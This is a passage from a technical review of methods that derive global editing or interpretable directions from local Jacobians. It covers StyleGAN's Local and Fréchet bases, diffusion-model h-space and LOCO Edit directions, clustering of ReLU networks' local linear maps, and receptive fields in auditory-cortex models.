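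Small changes in z move w furthest along the first few uᵢ, and the result is still a vector that the mapping network can produce. PCA in a tiny neighbourhood of w would find the same directions, because adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation c to z gives w a covariance of c²JJᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the uᵢ. So the Local Basis is PCA around one point, while GANSpace runs PCA on the whole space of w.

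This Jacobian goes only as far as w, so a direction ranks high if the mapping network spreads w along it, whether or not the image changes much. In practice, though, higher-ranked directions also change the image more. In a follow-up paper, the same group measured the change in the image along each uᵢ and found that it shrank as i increased.

On a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, moves of up to length 12 along the leading GANSpace and SeFa directions badly damaged the images, while moves along the Local Basis did much less damage. Choi and colleagues think the global directions carry w outside the set of vectors that the mapping network produces, where the synthesis network was not trained. They also tried a curved path, recomputing the Local Basis after each short step and continuing along whichever new vector had the largest absolute cosine similarity to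 the previous one.

### Whether a shared basis can exist

Averaging local bases is useful only if the bases at different images have something in common. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the first k local vectors at different points, measuring distance by the principal angles between them. Subspaces at two random points were much further apart than subspaces at two points only 0.1 apart in z. They did have something in common, though, because they were closer together than randomly chosen subspaces are.

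Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, turn this comparison into a score called Distortion. They first estimate how many local vectors matter at each point by going down the list of singular values and stopping at the first one that random noise could explain. They estimate the noise level from the smaller values. The singular values are so uneven that this test alone keeps more than 200 directions, so they discard the smallest values beforehand. The estimate depends on that cutoff. When they discard values below a tenth of the largest, they estimate 44 dimensions at one example point.

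For two subspaces of dimension k with principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ, the distance is the root mean square angle,

d = √((θ₁² + … + θₖ²)/k).

If the two points have different estimated dimensions, k is the smaller one. Distortion is then a ratio of two averages:

Distortion = (average d between random points) / (average d between points 0.1 apart in z).

A low score should mean that one global basis can serve the whole space. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality. A pretrained image classifier converts real and generated images into feature vectors, and each set of vectors is summarised by its mean m and covariance matrix C. The score is

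FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

so lower is better. (It shares a name with the Fréchet mean because both go back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.) They edited images along the first Local Basis vector and along the first GANSpace component, and took the difference in FID as the price of using a global direction. Across the layers of the mapping network, this gap correlated with Distortion at 0.98 in a model of cats and at 0.81 and 0.70 in two models of faces. The Fréchet paper gives 0.73 in place of 0.81.

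These correlations have one data point per layer, and the network has only eight layers. Even with all eight, a correlation of 0.70 would fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. Distortion can also look very good when no global basis could exist. This would happen if subspaces changed so quickly that neighbouring points disagreed as much as distant ones, because the ratio would then be close to 1. The numerator should therefore also be compared with random subspaces.

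Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that even if all the subspaces are identical, the score doesn't show which basis to choose within them. The Fréchet basis needs a separate step for that choice.

### Averaging in two steps

Choi and colleagues start with 1,000 random noise vectors. At each one, they compute the Local Basis and estimate the local dimension. They average the 1,000 estimates to get a single dimension d, then put the first d local vectors for each noise vector into the columns of a 512 × d matrix Mᵢ.

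The Fréchet basis method averages the subspaces before the vectors, because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can rotate from one image to the next while their span stays the same. The method also needs a common subspace before it can average the rotations, because two bases differ by a rotation only if they span the same subspace.

The average of ordinary points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. The Fréchet mean uses this property as a definition for anything that has distances, including subspaces. The set of all d-dimensional subspaces is called the Grassmannian, and the mean subspace S is the one that minimises

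Σᵢ [θ₁(S, Mᵢ)² + … + θ_d(S, Mᵢ)²],

where θⱼ(S, Mᵢ) is the j-th principal angle between S and the span of Mᵢ. Choi and colleagues find it by gradient descent.

To choose a basis within S, they take any orthonormal basis of it as the columns of a matrix M_S and look for the best rotation O. Each sample suggests a rotation, which they compute as follows:

1. Flip the sign of any column of Mᵢ whose inner product with the same column of M_S is negative.
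2. Compute M_Sᵀ Mᵢ, a d × d matrix that holds the coordinates of the local vectors after projection onto S.
3. Replace it with the nearest rotation matrix. If the matrix has the SVD PΣQᵀ, the nearest rotation is Rᵢ = P diag(1, …, 1, det(PQᵀ)) Qᵀ.

The third step is necessary because the local vectors do not lie exactly in S, so their projections are no longer perpendicular unit vectors. The determinant in the formula rules out reflections. Orthogonal matrices with determinant +1 and −1 form two separate pieces, and gradient descent cannot cross from one to the other. Those with determinant +1 make up the special orthogonal group, SO(d). The best rotation O is the matrix R in SO(d) that minimises

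Σᵢ ‖log(RᵀRᵢ)‖².

The matrix RᵀRᵢ is the rotation that takes R to Rᵢ. The norm of its matrix logarithm measures how far it turns, and the squared norm is twice the sum of the squared angles in the separate planes it acts on. The columns of M_S O are the Fréchet basis.

The second step can also be used without the first, to find a new basis within a subspace from GANSpace or SeFa. Choi and colleagues call this refinement, which lets them test the two steps separately.

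### Experiments on three face models

Choi and colleagues tested three models trained on FFHQ: the original StyleGAN and two versions of StyleGAN2. In each model they used layers 3 to 8 of the mapping network, because the dimension estimates were unstable in the first two layers. That gives 18 spaces, each with its own Fréchet basis. Layer 8 outputs w, and SeFa applies only to that layer.

Choi and colleagues used DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) to score how well the basis separates attributes. They wrote each w in coordinates along the basis, trained predictors of known attributes from those coordinates, and checked which coordinates each predictor relied on. The score is high when each coordinate matters for only one attribute. To get the attribute labels, they took 40 classifiers trained on another set of face photographs and ran them on 10,000 generated images.

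The Fréchet basis had a higher DCI score than GANSpace in 17 of the 18 spaces, all except layer 5 of the StyleGAN2 variant config E. To compare image quality, Choi and colleagues computed FID on 50,000 images edited along GANSpace's first component and on 50,000 edited along the Fréchet vector closest to it. They report that the Fréchet edits damaged images less.

The most informative comparison uses layer 8 of the standard StyleGAN2 model, with edits of length 2:

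| Basis | FID (lower is better) | DCI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet basis | 7.49 | 0.350 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace, refined | 8.63 | 0.336 |
| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa, refined | 7.89 | 0.337 |

Refining GANSpace closes about two thirds of the DCI gap between it and the Fréchet basis, and changing the subspace closes the rest. Refinement closes only about a fifth of the FID gap for GANSpace but about nine tenths for SeFa, so its contribution depends on the starting method. The DCI differences are small and have no error bars.

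FID scores need careful interpretation here, because a direction that left every image unchanged would get an excellent score. Choosing the Fréchet vector by its similarity to a GANSpace component reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It also means that each FID score describes one direction, not the whole basis.

Choi and colleagues also tested the choice of subspace by moving along the shortest path from the Fréchet subspace to the GANSpace subspace. Along this path, the principal angles to the GANSpace subspace all shrink at a constant rate. They divided the path into six equal parts, added one step beyond each end, and refined the basis and computed DCI at each point. They report that the Fréchet end scored best. However, their text places this end at position 0, while their formula and figure caption place it at position 1, with position 0 one step beyond it. If the formula is right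 and position 0 did score best, a subspace slightly past the Fréchet mean scores better than the mean itself.

The averaged basis scored higher than the local bases it came from. Choi and colleagues picked 100 points, sampled 1,000 neighbours around each, and computed DCI within each neighbourhood. In the standard StyleGAN2 model, the average was 0.740 for the Fréchet basis and 0.665 for the Local Basis, and the Fréchet basis also scored higher in the other two models. One explanation is that the SVD mixes features differently at each point and averaging cancels some of the mixing. But the neighbourhoods were large. The noise added to z had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 512 dimensions, so a typical neighbour was about 11 units from the centre, while z has a typical length of about 23. The Local Basis may have scored lower just because most of the test points were far from where it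 applies.

### Where the averaging can fail

The rotation step pairs local vectors by rank, matching the third vector at one sample with the third at every other, so it does not undo swaps in rank between samples. Suppose every local basis contains the same two perpendicular directions a and b, but a is stronger at half of the samples and b at the other half. Half of the bases are then (a, b) and the rest are (b, a). After the sign flips, (b, a) becomes (a, b) rotated by a quarter turn, for instance (b, −a). The mean of no turn and a quarter turn is an eighth of a turn, so the method returns two vectors at 45 degrees to a and b instead of a and b themselves.

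Pairing vectors by their largest absolute cosine would have recovered both a and b. Choi and colleagues had already used that rule in their curved paths, but the Fréchet basis does not. Vectors probably swap ranks often. In the space of w, the 150th singular value is about 0.5% of the first. If the values fell at a steady rate, each would be only about 3.5% smaller than the one before, so small differences between images could reorder them. Still, refinement improved both GANSpace and SeFa, so vectors of the same rank must agree often enough to be useful.

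The sign flips have a similar weakness. They depend on M_S, but the subspace step does not determine a particular basis of S. If a column of M_S is nearly perpendicular to the local vectors of that rank, tiny differences decide their signs, and vectors that agree may cancel. A different starting basis could then give a different Fréchet basis. Starting from a basis rotated to match one sample's Local Basis would make this less likely.

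Using one dimension d for all samples also causes problems in the subspace step. A sample with fewer than d meaningful directions must include directions that the noise test rejected, and a sample with more than d loses some meaningful ones. The principal angles give the rejected directions the same weight as the strongest. A stable subspace also needs a clear gap in the singular values after position d, and nothing ensures that there is one.

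The procedure returns a mean even when the subspaces have no direction in common. For two perpendicular lines in a plane, the line halfway between them minimises the total squared angle, and so does the line perpendicular to that one. The mean is therefore not unique, and neither candidate is a direction that the samples share. With 1,000 unrelated subspaces, gradient descent would still return d directions, and the basis alone would not show that the subspaces were unrelated.

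Choi and colleagues also tried minimising the squared differences between projection matrices instead of the squared angles, which amounts to minimising the sum of sin²θⱼ. This needs no gradient descent, because the solution is the top d eigenvectors of the average of the projection matrices MᵢMᵢᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the average squared length of its eigenvector's projection onto the local subspaces. An eigenvalue of 1 means that every sample's subspace contains the direction, while unrelated 50-dimensional subspaces in 512 dimensions would give eigenvalues near 0.1. The eigenvalues could therefore be used to check how many of the Fréchet basis's d directions the samples really share. Choi and colleagues compared only the resulting bases, and the Fréchet basis scored better in five of six layers on both FID and DCI.

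StyleGAN's local subspaces overlap more than random ones, so the Fréchet basis averages subspaces that have something in common. It also passes an intervention test, since its directions edit images that were not used to compute them. But the experiments do not recompute the basis from a second set of 1,000 samples, which would show whether it yields the same vectors, or test a mapping network with randomised weights. They therefore don't rule out that some of the overlap comes merely from the weights being the same for every input, as they are in an untrained network too.

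### What later work kept

Later work seems to have used the local bases more than their average. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023) limits StyleGAN edits to a bounded region spanned by the Local Basis of the image being edited. *LatentGandr* (2026), a tool for exploring generators visually, applies PCA to small neighbourhoods and compares the results with a single global PCA like GANSpace's. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) also computes a separate basis for each image, and in Stable Diffusion that basis changes with the text prompt too. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), however, constructs global directions by averaging the closest local directions from different images.

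## Matching directions across images in diffusion models

The Fréchet basis matches singular vectors by rank. In 2023, researchers studying diffusion models instead matched each vector with the one it most resembled. Training a diffusion model mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise n,

xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) n,

and teaches a network to predict n from xₜ. The timestep t runs from 0, where the image is clean, to T, where αₜ is close to zero and almost nothing of the image remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at T and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

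### The U-Net bottleneck

The network in these studies is usually a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image in stages while adding channels, its second half enlarges it, and skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. The smallest layer, in the middle, is called the bottleneck. In a model of 256 × 256 face photographs, the input has 196,608 numbers and the bottleneck has 512 channels of 8 × 8, or 32,768 numbers.

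Kwon, Jeong and Uh found in 2022 that adding the same vector to the bottleneck activations makes the same kind of change in different images. A longer vector makes a stronger change, and the effects of several vectors add up. They named the space of these activations h-space.

The bottleneck determines only part of the image. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every timestep without changing the noise. This swapped broad properties such as gender but not the backgrounds. A list of features found in h-space would therefore be incomplete even if every entry were correct.

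### Singular vectors without the Jacobian

A Jacobian between the noisy image and the bottleneck has about 6.4 billion entries. Power iteration finds its leading singular vectors without storing it. Multiplying any vector by JᵀJ scales its component along the right singular vector vᵢ by σᵢ². After enough multiplications of a random starting vector, the component along v₁ dwarfs the rest. For a function f and a vector v, automatic differentiation gives the product in two steps:

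1. The vector w = Jv is the derivative of f(x + av) with respect to the single number a, at a = 0.
2. The vector Jᵀw is the gradient of the inner product f(x)·w with respect to x, with w held fixed.

Subspace iteration does this for k vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after every round, because otherwise they would all turn towards v₁. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports running times of ten seconds for three vectors and three to four minutes for 50 on one consumer graphics card.

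Each round multiplies the error in the i-th vector by about (σₖ₊₁/σᵢ)². If σᵢ is twice σₖ₊₁, each round removes three quarters of the error, but if σᵢ is only 2% larger, each round removes about 4%. The last few vectors in a block are therefore the least reliable. Stopping early can make vectors from two images differ even when the Jacobians are the same.

### Averaging the closest matches

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues decompose the Jacobian of the bottleneck (h-space) with respect to the noisy image xₜ. Each right singular vector vᵢ is a pattern to add to the noisy image, and the left singular vector uᵢ is the resulting change in the bottleneck. They compare images through the uᵢ because they trust distances in h-space more than distances between noisy pixels. To keep the Jacobian small, they sum-pool the bottleneck's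 feature map, which discards where in the image a change happens. They keep just enough directions to reach half the sum of the squared singular values, about 25 at timestep T and about 100 at 0.25T.

They first tested whether the directions recur across samples. For pairs among 100 samples at T, they compared each direction at one sample with every direction at the other and recorded the largest cosine similarity. These similarities were higher than for random directions, and the top-ranked directions matched best.

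However, the inputs at T are pure noise, so the test found agreement where the inputs differ least in content. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. A U-Net with randomised weights would have been a more informative comparison.

The averaging then works as follows:

1. Draw a number of noise images and compute the top n left singular vectors at each.
2. Use the vectors of the first image as n running totals.
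3. For each further image, reorder its vectors by similarity to the totals, flip any vector whose inner product with its total is negative, and add them.
4. Divide each total by the number of images.

This works even when singular vectors change rank between images or have arbitrary signs. On models of faces and dogs, the averaged directions made the same changes to different images, such as turning the head, ageing the face or altering the fur. The evidence is a selection of example edits, which Park and colleagues labelled by eye.

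They warn that an averaged direction can leave the local tangent space, the span of the top n vectors uᵢ at the image being edited. So before each edit, they project the average ū onto that span, rescale it to length 1, and convert it to an input direction v = VUᵀū, where the columns of U and V are the image's own singular vectors. This requires decomposing the Jacobian at every image, which the global directions were meant to avoid.

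The conversion also changes the direction of the edit, because it replaces each uᵢ with vᵢ without dividing by σᵢ. For example, if ū lies halfway between u₁ and u₂, whose singular values are 2 and 1, moving along v changes the bottleneck along 2u₁ + u₂, which is about 18 degrees from ū.

Projection can also make a meaningless direction look meaningful. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* added random directions to the noisy image and got degraded pictures. When it first projected the random directions onto the local subspace, it got clean changes, for example in pose. A clean edit after projection is therefore weak evidence that the averaged direction means anything, unless the same edit recurs across many images.

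### What averaging discards

The length of an average of unit vectors shows how closely they agree. For many vectors with an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the length is about √ρ, so it is 1 for identical vectors and 0.5 for an average cosine of 0.25. For 100 unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space, it is somewhat more than 0.1, because the matching and sign flips increase their agreement. Rescaling the average to length 1 removes this information, although reporting the original length would take no extra computation.

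Averaging also blurs features that only some images have. Suppose 10 images out of 100 share a direction exactly and the other 90 contribute unrelated vectors. The shared part of the average has length 0.1 and the unrelated part about 0.095, so the result points about 44 degrees away from the feature.

The procedure averages only the uᵢ, so it also loses the pairing between input and output directions. Two images may produce the same change in the bottleneck from quite different input patterns, and the average would not show this. It discards the singular values as well, so a direction with a large singular value in one image counts no more than a direction with a small one.

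### Timestep and prompt

Directions from different images agree less as the noise is removed. Park and colleagues found that a few singular values dominate at the noisiest timestep, T, while the values are much more even at small t, and they caution that global directions are then hard to define. More even values are also closer together, so some of the disagreement could come from singular vectors rotating within the subspace they span.

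*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* compares whole 50-dimensional subspaces, so rotating the singular vectors within a subspace doesn't affect the comparison. Among 15 samples, the subspaces were closest at timestep T and moved apart as t decreased. This makes it more likely that the directions really differ between images, unless there is no clear gap between the 50th and 51st singular values.

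That paper transfers directions from one image to another instead of averaging them. It projects uᵢ from the first image onto the subspace of the second, rescales it and converts it to an input direction. This produced the same edit on other images at timestep T but worked poorly at 0.6T. Edits at T change coarse properties such as age or species, while those at 0.6T change details such as nose colour or facial expression. The directions that images share most clearly are therefore the ones that change coarse properties.

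In Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, Park and colleagues found global directions only within a single prompt. The second paper compared subspaces for 50 captions and found that similar captions gave similar subspaces, most clearly at the noisiest steps. Below about 0.7T, the prompt had less and less influence. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions made the pictured animal more like a lion, so directions may agree within one prompt mainly because of the prompt. In models without prompts, directions agree best across images at T, but edits at T caused drastic and unexpected changes in Stable Diffusion.

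### Broad changes and local changes

Haas and colleagues looked for directions in h-space using either many images or a single one. In the many-image method, they generated faces, recorded the bottleneck activations and ran PCA at each timestep. They then combined the j-th components from all timesteps into one editing direction. Because this matches components only by rank, parts of an edit could work against each other if components swap ranks or flip sign between timesteps. Still, several directions clearly changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random directions of the same length barely changed the face.

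For a single image, Haas and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the bottleneck, with xₜ held fixed. Moving the bottleneck activations along its leading right singular vectors opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. PCA had found no such local changes except the smile. Applying these single-image directions to other faces produced similar changes.

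How open the eyes are accounts for little of the variation between faces, so PCA can miss this feature even if the same direction opens the eyes in every face. Failing to find a feature in a pooled analysis is therefore weak evidence that it isn't global.

The two groups disagree about PCA. Park and colleagues ran it on bottleneck activations from 1,000 images and got distorted or entangled edits, which mostly altered colour. Their models and editing procedure differed from those of Haas and colleagues, which may explain the disagreement. Haas and colleagues found both their methods harder to interpret on churches and bedrooms than on faces, which appear in a standard position in the training data.

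Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, separate broad from local changes within one image. They divide the image into regions, such as the eyes, the mouth and the rest, and take the Jacobian J⁽ⁱ⁾ of the predicted noise in each region i with respect to the bottleneck. They then split it as

J⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ C⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾.

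The rows of the joint parts C⁽ⁱ⁾ all span the same 30-dimensional subspace of h-space. The rows of each individual part A⁽ⁱ⁾ span a five-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it, and no direction may lie in every region's individual subspace. Kouzelis and colleagues minimise the total squared error under these constraints with an existing iterative algorithm, JIVE (joint and individual variation explained). To make this computationally feasible, they first replace each J⁽ⁱ⁾ = USVᵀ with SVᵀ, truncated to 50 rows. This drops the output directions but keeps the leading input directions and their singular values.

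Edits along the joint directions changed the whole face, while edits along the individual directions stayed mostly within their region. Without the split, editing the lips in one portrait also changed the glasses and the colour of the cheeks. The constraints do not require the individual subspaces of two regions to be perpendicular, so a direction for the mouth can still have some effect on the eyes.

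Kouzelis and colleagues say that the directions carry over to other images, but they use "joint" to mean shared between regions of one image. Applying the same decomposition to Jacobians from different images would separate what the images share from what is specific to each, without having to match individual vectors.

### Does a transferred edit show a shared feature?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, make the strongest claim about transfer. Their method, LOCO Edit, dates from 2024. It does not use the bottleneck, so it also works on transformer-based diffusion models, which have none. It uses the model's current estimate of the clean image,

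x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε(xₜ, t)) / √αₜ,

where ε(xₜ, t) is the predicted noise. Chen and colleagues choose a region and take one of the top five right singular vectors of the Jacobian of x̂₀ within it. They then remove the vector's components along the top five right singular vectors for the rest of the image, and add the result to xₜ at a single timestep between 0.5T and 0.7T. For another image, they add the same vector without computing a new Jacobian.

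A network's leading features at a given input can depend on whether its output is taken to be the predicted noise or the predicted image x̂₀. If J_ε is the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to xₜ, the Jacobian of x̂₀ is (I − √(1 − αₜ) J_ε)/√αₜ. Subtracting from the identity roughly reverses the order of the directions, so those that affect the predicted noise most tend to affect the predicted image least.

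Chen and colleagues argue for transfer from two properties of this Jacobian. One is low rank. Between about 0.2T and 0.7T, fewer than a tenth of the possible directions account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, in both U-Nets and transformers. The other is local linearity. Near 0.7T, the first-order approximation stays close to the true output even for a step of length 40. (A step in a direction to which the network hardly responds would pass this test easily, because neither the approximation nor the true output would change much.)

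The distance over which linearity holds is shorter than the distance between images. Two independent noise images the size of those in CIFAR-10, one of the datasets they tested, are about 78 apart, so the Jacobian may change between them.

Their theorem gives more support for a shared subspace than for shared directions. It assumes that the images come from a mixture of K Gaussians, each spread evenly over its own low-dimensional subspace, with all the subspaces perpendicular. The ideal estimate of the clean image is then

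E[x₀ | xₜ] = √αₜ Σₖ wₖ MₖMₖᵀxₜ,

where MₖMₖᵀ projects onto the k-th subspace and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The rank of the Jacobian is at most the sum of the subspace dimensions, and as t approaches T its leading singular vectors span all the subspaces together. But in that limit every weight approaches 1/K, so all the nonzero singular values become equal in proportion. The span is then the same for every image, while the individual singular vectors within it are arbitrary. Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledge gaps between the theorem and real models, whose Jacobians have high rank near both ends of the process.

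The experiments are more encouraging. Human raters judged 91% of transferred LOCO edits successful, compared with 14% for the method of *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* and 24% for directions from J_ε. An edit counted as successful only if it changed the target and left unrelated regions alone, which disadvantages methods that find broad changes. LOCO's masking and projection are designed to produce such edits, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the choice of Jacobian. LOCO's success rate was lower on the original images, at 80%, so the two rates probably come from different selections of edits.

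The transfer may be partly due to the photographs being aligned. A LOCO direction is a pattern of pixels, and Chen and colleagues show that the patterns for eyes, lips and noses look like those features. They also note that the patterns tend to sit near the centre because the objects in these datasets do. An eye-shaped pattern from one centred portrait will therefore land on the eyes in most others. But the edits also worked after moderate shifts in position and changes of dataset, and they did almost nothing when the target image lacked the relevant feature. This suggests that the effect also depends on how the network responds to the pattern.

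Even so, a direction can transfer across images without being a feature. The earlier example had two features with input directions at 0 and 60 degrees and perpendicular output directions. When both gates are 1, the leading singular vector lies at 30 degrees, and moving along it activates both features equally. On another image, with gates of 2 and 1, the same move changes the output in a direction only 18 degrees from the first. On an image with neither feature, both gates are closed and the move has no effect. The direction therefore transfers between images that have both features, even though it is a mixture of the two.

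## Clustering local linear maps and gradients

The averaging methods for StyleGAN and diffusion models return one set of directions for all images, even when the images have little in common. Clustering instead sorts inputs into groups with similar local maps and describes each group separately, so a direction only has to keep its meaning within its group. The result depends on the distance measure used to compare maps and the number of groups allowed.

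### Merging the regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly affine on each one. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) treats the data in each region as a cluster and measures how much each input variable matters there. A network can have almost as many regions as training inputs, so *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) extracts the local maps and then merges similar ones.

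To extract the maps, they run every training input through the network and list the distinct gate patterns. For each pattern, they compute the local linear model's coefficients and intercept and count the training inputs that produce that pattern. Their networks have a single output, so each Jacobian is one row of coefficients. Its only right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is that row scaled to length 1.

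On FICO credit records, one network had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training inputs. In 98% of these regions, all the training inputs belonged to the same class, usually because there was only one input. The local map is exact even there, but we can't tell from a single input whether the map matters anywhere else.

The merging works as follows:

1. Average the training inputs in each region to get its centre, and link each region to its nearest neighbours.
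2. Treat every region as a cluster, and keep joining the linked clusters whose coefficients and intercepts are closest until K clusters remain.
3. Merge any cluster with few inputs (for instance, fewer than 30) into the nearest large one.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the training data in each cluster.

Sudjianto and colleagues chose K by trying values up to 20, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets are artificial. One is a wave whose frequency changes, and the other is two concentric circles of points that the network has to tell apart. They scored the classification tasks by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

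| Dataset | Regions in one network | Average number of clusters | Test score of the network | Test score after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 64 | 10.3 | squared error 0.049 | squared error 0.072 |
| Circles | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 155 | 4.0 | squared error 0.0074 | squared error 0.0079 |
| FICO credit records | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 |

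On the FICO data, a single logistic regression often did as well as the network, so the differences among the network's thousands of local maps hardly affected accuracy.

The circles show the opposite problem because their gradients don't form separate groups. A classifier that separates an inner circle from an outer one has a gradient that points towards or away from the centre, so the gradient turns steadily through 360 degrees as the input moves around the circle. Any border between clusters is therefore arbitrary.

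Sudjianto and colleagues also merged the 62 regions of a small network that predicts home loan defaults into three clusters, and the test AUC rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839. In one cluster, which contained mostly defaults, the most important variable was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In a cluster of mostly sound loans, it mattered whether the loan dated from before the financial crisis. The clusters are easy to interpret, but the three-way split may not be necessary, because the largest cluster's model alone scored 0.854 on the whole training set and the three models together scored 0.853.

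These scores measure how well the merged models predict the data, not how well they describe the network. Step 4 discards the network's coefficients and fits new ones to the correct answers. On the FICO data, a merged model predicts better than the network, so it cannot be a faithful copy of it.

Two other choices suit prediction better than finding global features. The distance includes the intercept, so two regions with identical Jacobians can count as different. Only neighbouring regions can merge directly, so a map that recurs in two distant parts of the input space will probably end up in two clusters.

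*ExplainReduce* (2025) avoids refitting by using a greedy algorithm to select a small subset from a large collection of local explanatory models. One possible goal is to cover a given share of the inputs, meaning that each has at least one selected model that is accurate enough. Each selected model is an original local explanation, whereas an average of several may not match the network anywhere.

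Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, cluster gate patterns instead of coefficients. They first train a wide student network with one hidden layer to imitate the original, because a deep network has too many patterns. Each cluster k has a centre μₖ with one entry per hidden unit, and the distance from an input with gates s is

Dₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 + (ω − 1)sⱼ] (sⱼ − μₖⱼ)²,

where n is the number of hidden units. The weight ω is greater than 1, so mismatches on active units count more. An input belongs to cluster k in proportion to exp(−βDₖ), and training gradually raises β until most inputs belong almost entirely to one or a few clusters. Each cluster gets its own sparse linear model. A separate logistic regression predicts the cluster from the input, which shows what distinguishes the groups.

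Cheng and colleagues report accuracy competitive with similar methods. They also analyse an idealised case and find that using more clusters can fit the function better, but makes a small change in the input more likely to move it to another cluster.

Gate patterns are an imperfect substitute for Jacobians. Some gates greatly affect the Jacobian when switched and others hardly affect it, but the distance Dₖ does not account for this. The clusters also describe the student, which may use different gates from the original network even where the two compute the same function.

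### Distances that ignore arbitrary signs

With several outputs, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so ordinary clustering can produce badly wrong groups. Suppose two features have input directions v at 0 degrees and w at 60 degrees, and the software returns each with either sign. The data then contain v, −v, w and −w. K-means places each point with the nearest cluster average. Set to find two clusters, it returns {v, w} and {−v, −w}, which combines different features and separates copies of the same one.

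The simplest solution is to cluster the whole Jacobians. This requires no decomposition, so arbitrary signs and near-equal singular values cause no problems. The distance between two Jacobians J and J′ is ‖J − J′‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Dividing each Jacobian by its own norm first makes the comparison independent of overall magnitude.

Large Jacobians are expensive to store, but their inner product also follows from their singular values and vectors:

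⟨J, J′⟩ = Σᵢⱼ σᵢσ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ).

Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves every term unchanged. Keeping only the leading singular pairs approximates the sum, and the pairs don't need to be matched between inputs. But the strongest directions dominate the sum, so two maps can look alike even if they differ in many weak features.

For clustering individual directions, projectors work:

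‖vvᵀ − v′v′ᵀ‖² = 2 − 2(v·v′)².

This distance is zero when v′ = −v, and it also works for subspaces of several dimensions. Diametrical clustering, which Dhillon and colleagues introduced in 2003, applies the idea to k-means by assigning each vector to the centre with the largest squared inner product. *The Multivariate Watson Distribution* (2011) shows that diametrical clustering is a special case of fitting a mixture of probability distributions that treat x and −x alike. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) gives a toy example in which diametrical clustering recovers two groups that ordinary k-means misses, whether k-means is run with two clusters or four.

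A distance that uses only vvᵀ also ignores some real differences, such as the opposite slopes of x² at x = 1 and x = −1. Comparing pairs keeps the distinction, because

‖uvᵀ − u′v′ᵀ‖² = 2 − 2(u·u′)(v·v′)

does not change when u and v flip together but does when only one of them flips.

### Receptive fields that change from moment to moment

Two local maps can also differ by a transformation we already understand, such as a change in strength or a shift in time. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) measured such transformations in models of the human auditory cortex and removed them before clustering.

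Keshishian and colleagues recorded brain activity from five epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted for treatment, while they listened to half an hour of stories. For each of 97 recording sites, they trained a separate ReLU network to predict the activity from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound. At 87 sites, the network predicted better than a linear model. Each network's input has 32 frequency bands and 40 time steps, and its output is one number, so its Jacobian is a 32 × 40 grid of weights. Each weight describes how energy at one frequency and time lag raises or lowers the predicted response. Neuroscientists call such a grid a receptive field. Keshishian and colleagues call this one a dynamic spectrotemporal receptive field because it changes with the sound.

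Visual inspection suggested three kinds of change. The grid could get stronger or weaker while keeping its pattern (gain change), the pattern could slide along the time axis (temporal hold), or the pattern itself could change (shape change).

Temporal hold occurs because the 400-millisecond window moves. A click that was 50 milliseconds ago is 60 milliseconds ago one step later. If the receptive field also slides back by one step, the network is still responding to the same click, even though the two grids differ entry by entry. To detect this, Keshishian and colleagues correlate the grid at one moment with the grid n steps later, with and without shifting the later one back by n steps. The largest n for which the shift significantly improves the correlation is the site's temporal hold. It averaged about 100 milliseconds in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, and 157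 milliseconds in the superior temporal gyrus, a higher area.

To measure how much the shapes vary, they shift each grid to match the average grid as closely as possible, recompute the average, and repeat until the shifts stop changing. They then flatten each grid into a column of a matrix and divide the sum of the matrix's singular values by the largest one. The result is 1 if all the grids are multiples of one pattern, so changes in gain alone do not increase it.

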